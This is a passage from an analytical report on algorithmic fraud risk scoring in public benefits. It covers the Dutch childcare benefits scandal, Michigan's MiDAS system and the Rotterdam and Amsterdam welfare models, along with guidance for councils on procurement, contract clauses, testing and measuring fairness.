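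The regulator could confirm the use of this indicator only for March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had kept no record of how it trained the model before March 2016.

### How past checks can bias a model

A model trained on old cases can reproduce investigators' habits. In an invented example, two groups each submit 1,000 applications, of which 100 are wrong. Officials distrust the second group, so they check 300 of its applications at random and only 100 from the first. They find 30 errors in the second group and 10 in the first. If the agency labels every unchecked application as correct, the training data show an error rate of 3 per cent in the second group and 1 per cent in the first. The model then directs even more checks to the second group, and the errors they find are added to its training data.

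This is a feedback loop, and it arises even though every recorded error is real. The agency can avoid it in this example by training only on the applications that officials checked, because the error rate among those is 10 per cent in both groups. This fails if officials judge the distrusted group more strictly, or if they choose which of its applications to check by rumour rather than at random.

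There is some evidence that Toeslagen's model came to treat foreigners as higher risk in this way. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), which imposed the first of two fines, records the finance minister's explanation that the model included the citizenship indicator because of what earlier checks had found. This does not prove a loop, since the earlier checks might have found a real difference, but the minister conceded that the indicator had no proper objective basis.

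In 2018 Toeslagen retrained the model and dropped citizenship as an indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors. The tax authority said that better public information and a better application form had reduced the number of mistakes. The decision did not rest on a judgement that using citizenship was unacceptable, and Toeslagen would presumably have kept the indicator if it had still been useful.

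### Fraud investigations run by people

In the summer of 2013 the tax authority set up a team called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), the "combined team for tackling facilitators". It targeted people who organised large-scale fraud, which in childcare usually meant agencies that place children with childminders. Its cases began with tips from the police, the municipal health service or other tax offices. A tip might be that a childminder's timesheets didn't add up, or that several people had logged in to the benefits website from one internet address.

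The team then had benefits stopped for whole groups of parents who used the agency, sometimes without warning and before anyone had examined the individual families. Officials accepted the risk of cutting off law-abiding parents, in what they called the 80/20 approach. In one such action in 2014, the tax authority stopped the benefits of hundreds of families and asked for evidence only afterwards. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, the decision turned out to be justified in just 27 cases.

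The tax authority told the regulator that it did not use risk scores to select cases for the team. Investigators occasionally looked up the scores of parents who were already under suspicion, to see whether many were high. So the model may have strengthened some suspicions, but on this account it did not start the group investigations. The tax authority is an interested party, and it had misled the regulator before. In July 2017 its director-general stated that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not select on nationality. Toeslagen corrected both statements in April 2019.

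Toeslagen used nationality more crudely in these investigations than in the model. From July 2013 an official could order monthly counts of applicants by nationality, to look for sudden increases. In 2014, after a tip about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, Toeslagen requested data on every Ghanaian who had recently applied for any of its benefits, including 6,074 applicants for childcare benefit. It did the same for Bulgarians. Unlike the model, these searches picked out people even if they also held Dutch nationality.

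Officials argued that a group with a shared background might point to organised abuse. The regulator found nothing in the searches to support that belief. A specification that covered only the risk model would not have applied to these simple database queries.

### The rule that the court upheld

Once officials had found an error, the size of the debt depended on the all-or-nothing approach. The law did not clearly require this approach. Van Nispen said parliament had failed to settle the meaning of Article 26 of the benefits law, and that this uncertainty played a part in the approach.

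Toeslagen decided the question in its own favour and went to court to obtain a precedent. The highest administrative court for these cases accepted Toeslagen's reading for years and reversed its position only on 23 October 2019. The court is a division of the Council of State, which had recommended a hardship clause in 2004. The House of Representatives concluded that the administrative courts had helped maintain a harshness "over and above what was prescribed by law".

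Officials and ministers had plenty of warning in the meantime. In August 2013 staff at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment wrote that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had believed a childcare company's advertisement for "free childcare" and did not know that the law forbade it. The social affairs minister received letters from affected parents in 2013 and 2014. In late 2014 the junior finance minister learned of the approach and asked questions about it, but changed nothing. One excuse the inquiry heard was that the courts had approved the practice.

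In Australia, the tribunal usually ruled against averaging and the department continued to use it, whereas the Dutch agency kept winning against parents. A public body cannot assume a sanction is proportionate because it survived an appeal, particularly if the agency itself sought the ruling.

Toeslagen had a financial reason not to change its practices. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. This arrangement lasted until 2019. Amnesty International calls it a perverse incentive, and it did reward officials for finding that a parent was entitled to nothing, whether or not any of them consciously acted on it.

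### The blacklist and the fines

The tax authority also kept a list of suspected fraudsters, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or "fraud signalling facility". Between November 2013 and February 2020 it listed about 270,000 people, including some 30,000 business owners. Some had committed fraud, but others were only under suspicion, or another agency had asked for information about them. Officials consulted the list when they assessed tax returns and benefit claims, and when they drew up risk models. An unproven suspicion about one person could therefore affect later decisions about them and how software scored other people.

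The regulator imposed two fines, both on the finance minister.

- **€2.75 million in November 2021**, made up of €750,000 for keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, €1 million for using nationality in the risk model and €1 million for using it in the fraud investigations.
- **€3.7 million in April 2022** for the blacklist. According to Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a law firm's timeline of privacy enforcement, the violations included having no legal basis, recording incorrect data and failing to secure the list. Nextens adds that the list contained information about people's nationality and health.

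Neither fine was for the wrongful debts, which lay outside the regulator's powers. As Nextens observed, one part of the government was fining another, so the penalty itself probably didn't hurt anyone who had made the decisions. The investigation behind the first fine was more useful, because it produced a public description of a system that parents, journalists and members of parliament had been unable to examine.

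### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

The inquiries give different impressions of the algorithm's importance, mostly because they addressed different questions. The data protection authority asked whether Toeslagen had processed nationality lawfully. It found that the model and the fraud investigations both discriminated, and estimated that the violations together affected hundreds of thousands of people, possibly more than a million. That figure counts everyone whose data Toeslagen misused, most of whom never received a wrongful debt.

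Parliament's 2020 inquiry examined what ministers had known about the hard line on fraud. It blamed the legislators, the tax authority and the courts, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021, a month after the report. The inquiry described the risk model briefly, but its terms of reference excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, so the fact that it did not report on the model's effects is not evidence that they were small.

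Amnesty International's report, *Xenophobic Machines*, focused on the model and called its use racial profiling. The government replied that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, since a score that rises when a person is not Dutch depends on nationality. In a written answer to the Dutch House of Representatives, the government also denied having selected people by ethnicity, surname or place of birth, but confirmed that officials could see second nationalities on their screens. Amnesty described the algorithm as a small, important and under-reported part of the scandal, though the report's title tends to obscure this.

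The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), examines the origins of the policy because the 2020 report had shown what happened but not why. Presenting the 2024 report, Van Nispen traced much of the misery to political choices made in designing the law, eight years before the model was introduced. These included paying the benefit in advance and leaving out a hardship clause.

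A rough calculation supports the idea that the model accounted for a minority of the debts. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent officials about 8,400 applications in the seven years from 2013 to 2019. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Even if every flagged application had belonged to a different parent and led to a wrongful debt, the model would have picked out only a fifth of that number. This is only an indication of scale, because the monthly figure may have varied and some who came forward may not have been victims.

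Without the model, the CAF team would still have stopped the benefits of whole groups, and parents would still have had to repay everything over a small error. Without the all-or-nothing approach, a parent whom the model wrongly flagged would still have suffered discrimination and a delayed payment, but the poorer family in the example would have owed €288. The all-or-nothing approach was the main reason errors ruined parents financially, while the model and the investigators both influenced which parents were affected.

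### What a usable specification contains

Dutch public bodies still seem not to write down important choices. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, surveyed a network of public agencies about their risk-selection tools and held group discussions with eleven of the agencies. The agencies generally had not explicitly considered discrimination when they developed and managed the tools, and some were still working out which tools they had. Large agencies appeared to have enough specialist knowledge, except about discrimination. Only 36 of the 86 agencies approached completed the questionnaire, so the results are indicative.

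The table compares Toeslagen's practice with what an invented local council with 40,000 benefit claims a year might write for a tool that checks housing claims.

| Item | Toeslagen's practice | The example council's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any "incorrect" application | Claims where the declared rent differs from the tenancy agreement |
| Permitted data | Dozens of indicators, including citizenship | Only data that bear on a condition in the benefit rules, with a reason for each item |
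| Excluded proxies | Citizenship stayed in until it stopped predicting errors | No nationality, birthplace, language, surname or postcode |
| Consequence of a flag | Payment could stop while the parent looked for evidence | Payment continues while an official tells the claimant what is in doubt and asks about it |
| Sanction | The whole year's benefit | The amount overpaid, with a penalty only if an official proves intent |

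The target should be something an official can confirm or rule out from the file. "Fraud" is a poor target for a small body because it depends on intent, which the data rarely show. A discrepancy in rent is much easier to check, and the council can describe it to the claimant in one sentence.

Proxies are the hardest item to get right. A proxy is a seemingly neutral fact that stands in for a forbidden one, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Deleting the nationality field from Toeslagen's fraud searches would not have been enough, because the same request form asked for three other facts that reveal a good deal about a person's origin: the date of immigration, the date the person received a citizen service number, and whether they had an address in the Dutch Antilles. The council should ask whether it would still want each item if that item revealed nothing about origin. Some items, such as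 residence status for foreign applicants, both reveal origin and affect entitlement. For those, the specification should use the legal condition itself, as the regulator proposed, rather than a rough substitute.

The council also needs to decide what a flag will lead to before it sees who gets flagged. If it keeps paying while it checks, it loses money when the suspicion is correct, but if it stops, the claimant goes without the money and may be unable to pay the rent. Even if its rule is to keep paying, the council could reasonably make an exception for strong evidence of identity fraud, as long as it writes the exception down and an official approves each use.

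A council often cannot choose the sanction because national law sets it. It can still check whether the law requires full repayment or whether someone has only interpreted it that way, and it should record the answer in the specification. If full repayment is compulsory, the people approving the tool should see a worked example of what a small mistake would cost a family.

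## Buying a system from a vendor

Most vendors sell a product they have already built for other customers, so a council can write a careful specification and still get something that doesn't match it. The council also mostly relies on the vendor, which knows the product better, to explain how it works and how often it goes wrong.

Two interview studies describe how local governments buy these systems. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees who handle technology or purchasing in seven US cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves. For *Spending wisely*, a study of purchasing by English councils from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Machirori and Studman (2024) interviewed 29 experts from 19 organisations, then held a workshop with 17 participants. Those taking part included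 suppliers, regulators and people with council experience. Neither study can show how common a problem is. The American sample leans towards large cities, so smaller ones may well be worse off.

### From stating the need to renewing the contract

Problems can start before a council issues a tender. Machirori and Studman heard that some councils buy AI because they feel pressure to innovate, save money and keep up with others. A council that starts from a product it has seen will tend to describe that product as its need. If it states the problem instead, such as too many errors in declared rent, it might find that it needs a better form, which helped reduce mistakes in Dutch childcare claims. Data specialists could point this out, but some told the researchers that they joined the discussion only after colleagues had decided.

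In a formal tender, the public body publishes its requirements and vendors send proposals. One US city had about ten employees score each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then invited the top three vendors to give demonstrations. Technical reviewers usually look at security, ease of use and compatibility with existing software. They tend to assume that the program works, so often nobody asks whether its predictions are accurate. Cities that do ask may not be able to judge the answer. A privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that her department requested performance statistics from vendors but couldn't tell whether the figures were acceptable.

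Vendors normally choose the examples for their demonstrations. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. In England, some vendors exaggerated how widely other councils used their product and how well it worked, which is easy when councils share so little information. A buyer can protect itself cheaply by phoning a few existing customers and bringing some of its own difficult cases to the demonstration.

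Buyers usually sign the contract before they have used the system, because vendors keep their products behind a paywall. Several city employees regretted the terms only after harm had appeared. Another city had trouble reaching its vendor and found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

When a buyer accepts a system, it agrees that the system works and often gives up its last chance to withhold a large payment. Unless the contract sets a measurable standard, the buyer has little basis for refusing to accept. Vendors often supplied no performance figures after acceptance. Staff in one city had to invent their own measures for a gunshot detector because the vendor offered neither results nor advice on how to assess it.

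By the time the contract is up for renewal, the council has trained its staff on the product and moved its records into it, so leaving is expensive. Some English councils gave vendors data without securing its return, or found they might have to pay for new information derived from it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some government contracts last a decade or more. A council that wants a real choice at renewal has to start looking for alternatives well before the contract ends.

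Recognising a vendor's bad answer helps only if someone has the power to act on it. One US city required an AI review before purchase, so when a vendor called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary", the official in charge refused to buy. Elsewhere, reviewers had no such power and purchases went ahead despite unsatisfactory answers, much as Robodebt went ahead despite lawyers' objections.

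### Purchases that nobody reviews

Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities acquire most AI without a formal tender. They based this on interviews rather than a count of purchases, but the routes they describe are easy to recognise:

- **Small purchases.** Employees can buy cheap software with a government payment card. The price limit exists to concentrate scrutiny on expensive projects, but price says little about what a tool could do to a resident.
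- **Free tools, trials and donations.** One city ran a pilot that cost $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. Palantir, a data-analysis company, donated predictive policing software to New Orleans.
- **Add-ons.** Some vendors refused to let cities opt out of new AI features in their existing software. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it disliked the AI notetaker, but a city cannot so easily give up software that its daily work depends on.
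- **Shared contracts.** A city can adopt a contract that another government has negotiated. This saves time, but the city often cannot add terms of its own.

Machirori and Studman also heard of suppliers who ignored the official routes and sold directly to council staff.

Most attempts to reform AI purchasing focus on tenders and contracts, so they miss all of this. Three of the seven US cities had therefore set up a separate AI review. One built the review into the online system that handles all its purchases, and another sent even donated products through central review. For a benefits office, the simplest rule would be to require a named official's approval for any tool that could affect a claim, whatever its price. Staff would still have to recognise such a tool and report it.

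### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency bought its system formally, with a request for proposals, a main contractor and a second company to oversee the project. The system still falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 after a severe recession, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). State auditors thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. It responded with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). A state report said the system was designed to run "without human intervention".

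A December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case five claimants brought in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the agency and two companies divided the work. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, helped write the request for proposals, ran the office that managed the project and advised on fraud policy. FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its off-the-shelf product. The agency wrote the decision rules, which it called logic trees, and FAST turned them into code.

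From October 2013 the system could take a case from suspicion to debt collection by itself:

1. It looked for discrepancies between a claimant's records and what employers had reported.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. If no reply came, it recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same if the claimant ticked certain answers, even if they also said that they had not meant to give false information.
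4. It sent notices that ended any current benefits and demanded the overpayment, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, it had their tax refunds intercepted. The agency could then take money from their wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not establish. On CSG's advice, the agency also averaged income, as Robodebt later did, when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable details.

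Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming unemployment benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, and in May 2015 the agency treated her failure to reply as fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting the agency's emails, which she had no reason to read after she stopped claiming. The vendors argued that MiDAS had not decided her case alone, because an examiner had opened it. The court was not persuaded, because staff applied the same logic trees as MiDAS, which required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not reply.

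#### Who was responsible

The record on whether vendors were to blame is mixed. CSG recommended that an examiner review each proposed decision and that the questionnaire warn people what would happen if they did not answer, but the agency did neither. CSG also suggested removing answers that led to a finding of innocence, and changing a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. CSG had promised "independent oversight", but an agency manager said it mainly kept the project on schedule and on budget and checked that the software did what the agency had asked for. CSG's chief executive said that the state was responsible for complying with the law.

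Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice was not followed. According to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, he also said he had never reviewed whether the averaging was legal. The agency turned off automated fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice broke federal rules.

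The vendors' superior knowledge explains only part of what happened in Michigan, because the agency had written the rules and knew them. A better contract might have forced a test of the fraud findings before launch, but it could not have made the rules fair.

#### The review and the settlements

The agency then reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. The Associated Press (2017) reported that early results showed a 93 per cent error rate in the computer's findings. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that this rate covered findings that no human had reviewed, though accounts of the case often quote it as the error rate of the whole system. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)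 gave a reversal rate of 47.5 per cent for the cases it had reviewed that year from a group of about 28,000.

The finished review covered 62,784 cases and led to $20.8 million in refunds, according to a union newspaper, Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). It says the agency reversed 85 per cent of the accusations, which looks too high. If the May rate held for all 28,000 cases, the overall reversal rate could not have exceeded 77 per cent, even if the agency had reversed all the remaining cases. The 85 per cent may refer only to automated findings. Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Some of them had been overpaid by mistake, so a reversal does not always mean the person owed nothing.

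People had lost homes and cars or gone bankrupt by then. About 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement from the state, which a judge approved in January 2024 (Bridge Michigan, 2024). FAST and CSG settled a separate lawsuit by four claimants for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The state therefore paid nearly all of the compensation.

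### Asking vendors to describe their products

When the city of San José in California asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, the companies were reluctant to answer. City staff found that other governments had the same problem, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form what became the GovAI Coalition. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the group published its first templates in March 2024. The best known is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 questions for vendors on topics such as purpose, training data and performance. Another, the Vendor Agreement, is a set of contract terms that require a vendor to plan for incidents, fix them and let the government monitor and audit the system. Most cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues planned to use only the parts they considered most important.

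In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), researchers from the same group, later examined how well the FactSheet works. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, and scored 39 completed forms. Vendors were best at describing what their product was for, and 16 forms earned the top mark for this. On training data, 22 forms earned the lowest mark. On performance, 21 forms gave no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Some vendors answered the performance question by describing the staff time their product would save.

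One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". At that rate, the example council would get 4,000 wrong results a year from its 40,000 claims. A buyer can't tell from the figure whether these would be false flags or missed errors.

The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable list, so vendors treat them as advertisements. Kuehnert and colleagues, who volunteered with the coalition during the study, recommend using the form to start a conversation, not as proof of quality. That seems right, but a conversation doesn't bind the vendor, so the buyer should copy the answers it relies on into the contract, where a false statement can have consequences.

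### The clauses that matter

The fullest public template is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The clauses are voluntary and follow the EU's AI Act, but a buyer can also use them for an algorithmic system that the Act does not count as AI, such as a rule-based benefits calculator. The last column of the table lists additions that the example council might want.

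| Clause | Purpose | EU model text | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to logic and test data | Find out why a result is wrong | Documents that let the buyer or a third party assess compliance; source code and data sets under an optional clause | The decision rules in plain language, and every test case with its result |
| Audit | Check the vendor's statements after signing | One audit a year, or after a substantial modification; the buyer may publish the conclusions | An extra audit after a serious error or a lost appeal |
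| Acceptance threshold | Give the buyer grounds to refuse | Tests before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance | A maximum rate of false flags on the council's own past claims, with no final payment until the system passes |
| Notice of changes | Prevent updates from altering decisions unnoticed | New documents after each substantial modification | Notice 30 days before any change that could alter a result, and a right to postpone it |
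| Logs | Reconstruct a decision for an appeal | Automatic logs, handed over when the contract ends; live access is optional | The data, rule version and result for each claim, available on request |
| Exit and data return | Make it possible to leave | Return of the buyer's data in a common format, and deletion on request | Help with moving to another vendor, at a price fixed in advance |
| Liability | Make the party at fault pay | The vendor covers outside claims over intellectual property, data protection or equivalent rights | The cost of finding, correcting and repaying wrong decisions caused by the vendor's errors |

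The EU text is weakest on changes and liability. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that either affects compliance with the clauses and was not planned in the vendor's original assessment, or alters the assessed purpose. An adjustment to how the software rounds income could alter thousands of payments without clearly meeting that definition. The liability clause is also a poor fit for benefits, because a claimant with a wrongful debt may have no claim under data protection or intellectual property law. Even the broader wording in the table would have helped little in Michigan, where the agency wrote the faulty rules itself.

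Audit rights can be too expensive to use. The buyer pays its own auditor and owes the vendor a reasonable fee, unless the audit finds that the vendor broke its obligations. Councils that use the same product could split the cost. A council that can get only a few of these clauses should probably start with the acceptance threshold and the logs, because it can use both without reading the vendor's code.

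### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Vendors have reasons to disclose little about their systems. Several told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they write to a government may become public under freedom-of-information law, and one feared that it "could get right into your competitor's hands". Others build on models from larger companies and cannot describe training data they have never seen. Audits and paperwork also cost money, which vendors can add to the price. Small firms would find these costs hardest to bear, and Machirori and Studman's interviewees already thought the market favoured large suppliers. Another argument against disclosure is that dishonest claimants can adjust their answers if they know which facts raise a risk score.

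Confidential inspection addresses much of the concern that disclosure would reveal a vendor's methods to competitors and show claimants how to avoid being flagged. The vendor shows its rules, data and test results only to council staff or an independent auditor, who agree not to disclose them.

Some of vendors' secrecy claims are weak. Vendors refused to give US cities accuracy figures for different demographic groups, even though an error rate reveals very little about how a product works. A council can also measure errors itself by running its own cases through the system. If the software simply applies a benefits statute, the vendor can hardly claim to have invented the rule.

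An inspector cannot examine a component that the vendor itself cannot open, and a council without technical staff will have to hire someone who understands what the vendor shows them. Before a council promises a vendor confidentiality, it should check that freedom-of-information law allows it to keep that promise.

A person cannot contest reasons that only an auditor has seen. An optional EU clause requires the vendor to supply whatever the buyer needs to explain a particular result, and lets the buyer pass on as much as the affected person needs. This carries less risk of gaming than publishing the full scoring method, because it explains only one past decision to one person. If a vendor refuses these terms, a council should not use the product for decisions it may have to defend on appeal.

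## Testing a system before it is used

A vendor's figures describe how a product performed on someone else's cases, so a council needs to test it on its own cases. Tests can take anywhere from an afternoon to months, and the quicker ones should come first, because there is little point in measuring the accuracy of a tool that misapplies the law.

1. **Rules against the law.** Somebody who knows the benefit rules writes a set of cases and works out the right answers by hand before the software runs. The set should include awkward cases, such as a person who works for half the year, a blank field, or a claim that spans a change in rates. A single case of the half-year kind would have exposed Robodebt's income averaging.
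2. **Accuracy.** The council runs the tool on past claims that officials have checked and that the vendor did not use to build it. It counts the false flags and the wrong claims that the tool missed.
3. **Error rates by group.** The council repeats these counts separately for groups such as men and women, or citizens and foreigners.
4. **A shadow run.** The tool processes new claims for a few months while officials carry on as before, without seeing its results. Officials then check a sample of claims, including some that neither they nor the tool had found suspicious.

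The shadow run is slow, but testing the tool on previously investigated claims cannot replace it. Officials usually investigate a claim because something looked wrong, so those claims are far more likely to contain errors than the ordinary caseload. A shadow run also shows how often officials are wrong, which gives the council a baseline for the tool.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose the example council is considering a tool that picks out benefit claims for investigation. The council has 40,000 claims a year, of which 800 (2 per cent) are wrong. The tool flags 4,000 claims, including 70 per cent of the wrong ones.

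| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Correct claims | 3,440 | 35,760 | 39,200 |
| Total | 4,000 | 36,000 | 40,000 |

Only 14 per cent of the flags are right (560 of 4,000), and the tool flags 8.8 per cent of the people whose claims are correct (3,440 of 39,200). The tool still does much better than chance, since 4,000 claims picked at random would include about 80 wrong ones. Most of its flags are false because correct claims outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1.

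The base rate is the share of claims that are wrong. A test can mislead badly if its base rate differs from the real one. If half the claims in a test file were wrong, 89 per cent of this tool's flags would be right. Overall accuracy is also of little help. The tool classifies 90.8 per cent of the council's claims correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 98 per cent correctly.

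### What it costs to measure false flags

The council does not know the 8.8 per cent figure in advance and has to estimate it from a sample. To get within 3 percentage points, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it needs

1.96² × 0.088 × (1 − 0.088) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 343 correct claims.

About 2 per cent of the files will be wrong, so officials have to check about 350 random files in each group, or 1,400 files for four groups. At 45 minutes each, the work takes 1,050 hours, or 28 weeks for one full-time official.

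Even then, the results are rough. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is more than 4 percentage points, so if the tool flagged 8.8 per cent of people with correct claims in one group and 12 per cent in another, the council could not rule out chance. The 1,400 files would also contain only about 28 wrong claims, too few for a good estimate of how many errors the tool misses. The council could estimate false flags with less work by checking only flagged files, because it already knows how many claims were flagged in each group, but it would learn nothing about missed errors.

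Reliable figures for small groups may be impossible to get, even if officials check every file. If 100 of the council's claimants belong to a particular minority, officials should expect to find about nine false flags, but chance alone could produce anything from three to 14. The council could combine several years of claims, although the tool may change in that time, or pool its results with other councils that use the same product.

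Records do not always identify the groups a tool might treat differently. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the city's executive explained that staff do not ask benefit applicants about their religion or origin, so that this information cannot influence the decision. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder to find out whether a tool treats these groups differently.

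### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people and regularly checks whether they are still entitled to it. In 2017 it began using a machine-learning risk score to help choose whom to check. The consultancy Accenture built the first model, and the city took over its development in 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

Gemeente Rotterdam's draft report *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018) shows how easily a test can overstate a model's accuracy. The first data extract included the outcomes of past investigations, so the model "predicted" them perfectly. The project team removed those columns, but the model still associated living outside Rotterdam with being ineligible for benefits. Investigators had most likely corrected these people's addresses after discovering where they lived. The team had to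 reconstruct what the city had known about each person just before the investigation began.

The team then ran a well-designed trial in which investigators re-examined 151 people drawn from the 1,000 highest scores and 101 people drawn at random from all recipients, without knowing who belonged to which group. They stopped the benefit or demanded money back in 40.4 per cent of the high-scoring cases and 30.7 per cent of the random ones. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13 per cent of the time. The evidence was stronger for stopped benefits alone, which occurred in 22.5 per cent of the high-scoring cases and 8.9 per cent of the random ones. The team had wanted at least 300 investigations, but the steering group planned for only 250, partly for lack of capacity.

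The team concluded that the model worked and could save about €2 million a year. But 90 of the 151 high scorers went through an investigation that changed nothing. All 151 had been investigated before, compared with 31 per cent of the random group, so the model may have partly learned whom the city already tended to suspect. High scorers were also more likely to have left welfare for work or study before an investigation could start (8 per cent against 3). The team suspected that the model was unintentionally picking out people who were about to find a job.

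#### The journalists' reconstruction

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the version of the model that the city used in 2020 and 2021. The city refused to release the training data but later accidentally included them in the source code of some charts. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a model that put 315 pieces of information through 500 decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions.

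The inputs included age, gender, language skills and the length of a person's last relationship. Another 54 inputs came from caseworkers' subjective judgements. The software turned any comment in the general notes field into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. Age affected the score most, but only 52 of the 12,707 people in the training data were under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

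The journalists first compared the scores of different groups in the training data. They then made copies of the data in which they changed only one trait for everyone, to isolate its effect. People were 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score with poor Dutch as with good Dutch, and women were 1.25 times as likely as men. Giving everyone the traits of a migrant mother produced more than five times as many high-risk scores as giving everyone the traits of a single Dutch man.

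These figures show who was more likely to be flagged, but not who was wrongly flagged, because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations. The combined profiles may also include people who are very unlikely to exist, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler.

One AI ethicist who looked at the city's performance data called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, since the city's own evaluation found it 50 per cent better than random selection. But random checks had found some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21 per cent of cases. A 50 per cent improvement would raise this to about 32 per cent, so about two-thirds of the people investigated would have broken no rules.

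#### Tests that the city did not run

Rotterdam's programmers had written code to check whether the model flagged some groups more than others, but the city never ran it. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said the city had run similar tests, which found such differences. The city changed the model's inputs four times in response to problems of this kind and kept using the model.

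*Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a 2021 report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that responsibility for the model was poorly organised and that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods. The 2017 trial could not substitute for this evaluation, because the city built a new model every year.

The journalists report that the city suspended the model in 2021, but the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, says the city stopped using it in February 2022. Officials tried to develop a better version but gave up because they could not rule out bias. The register entry also says the model did not process age, which cannot be true of the version the journalists examined.

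### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing its own model, Smart Check, for new welfare applications in 2019. A caseworker reads each application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and to be right more often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

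The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets, housing and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The team trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs, but after six months it stopped cooperating and asked the city to end the experiment.

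#### Four measures of fairness

The city then had to decide what counted as fair. The table compares the figures that Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
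| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. Judging by the figures, officials had marked about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch cases in these data as worth investigating, but only 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. When these rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot simultaneously catch the same share of wrong claims in each group, flag the same share of correct claims in each, and have equally reliable flags for both.

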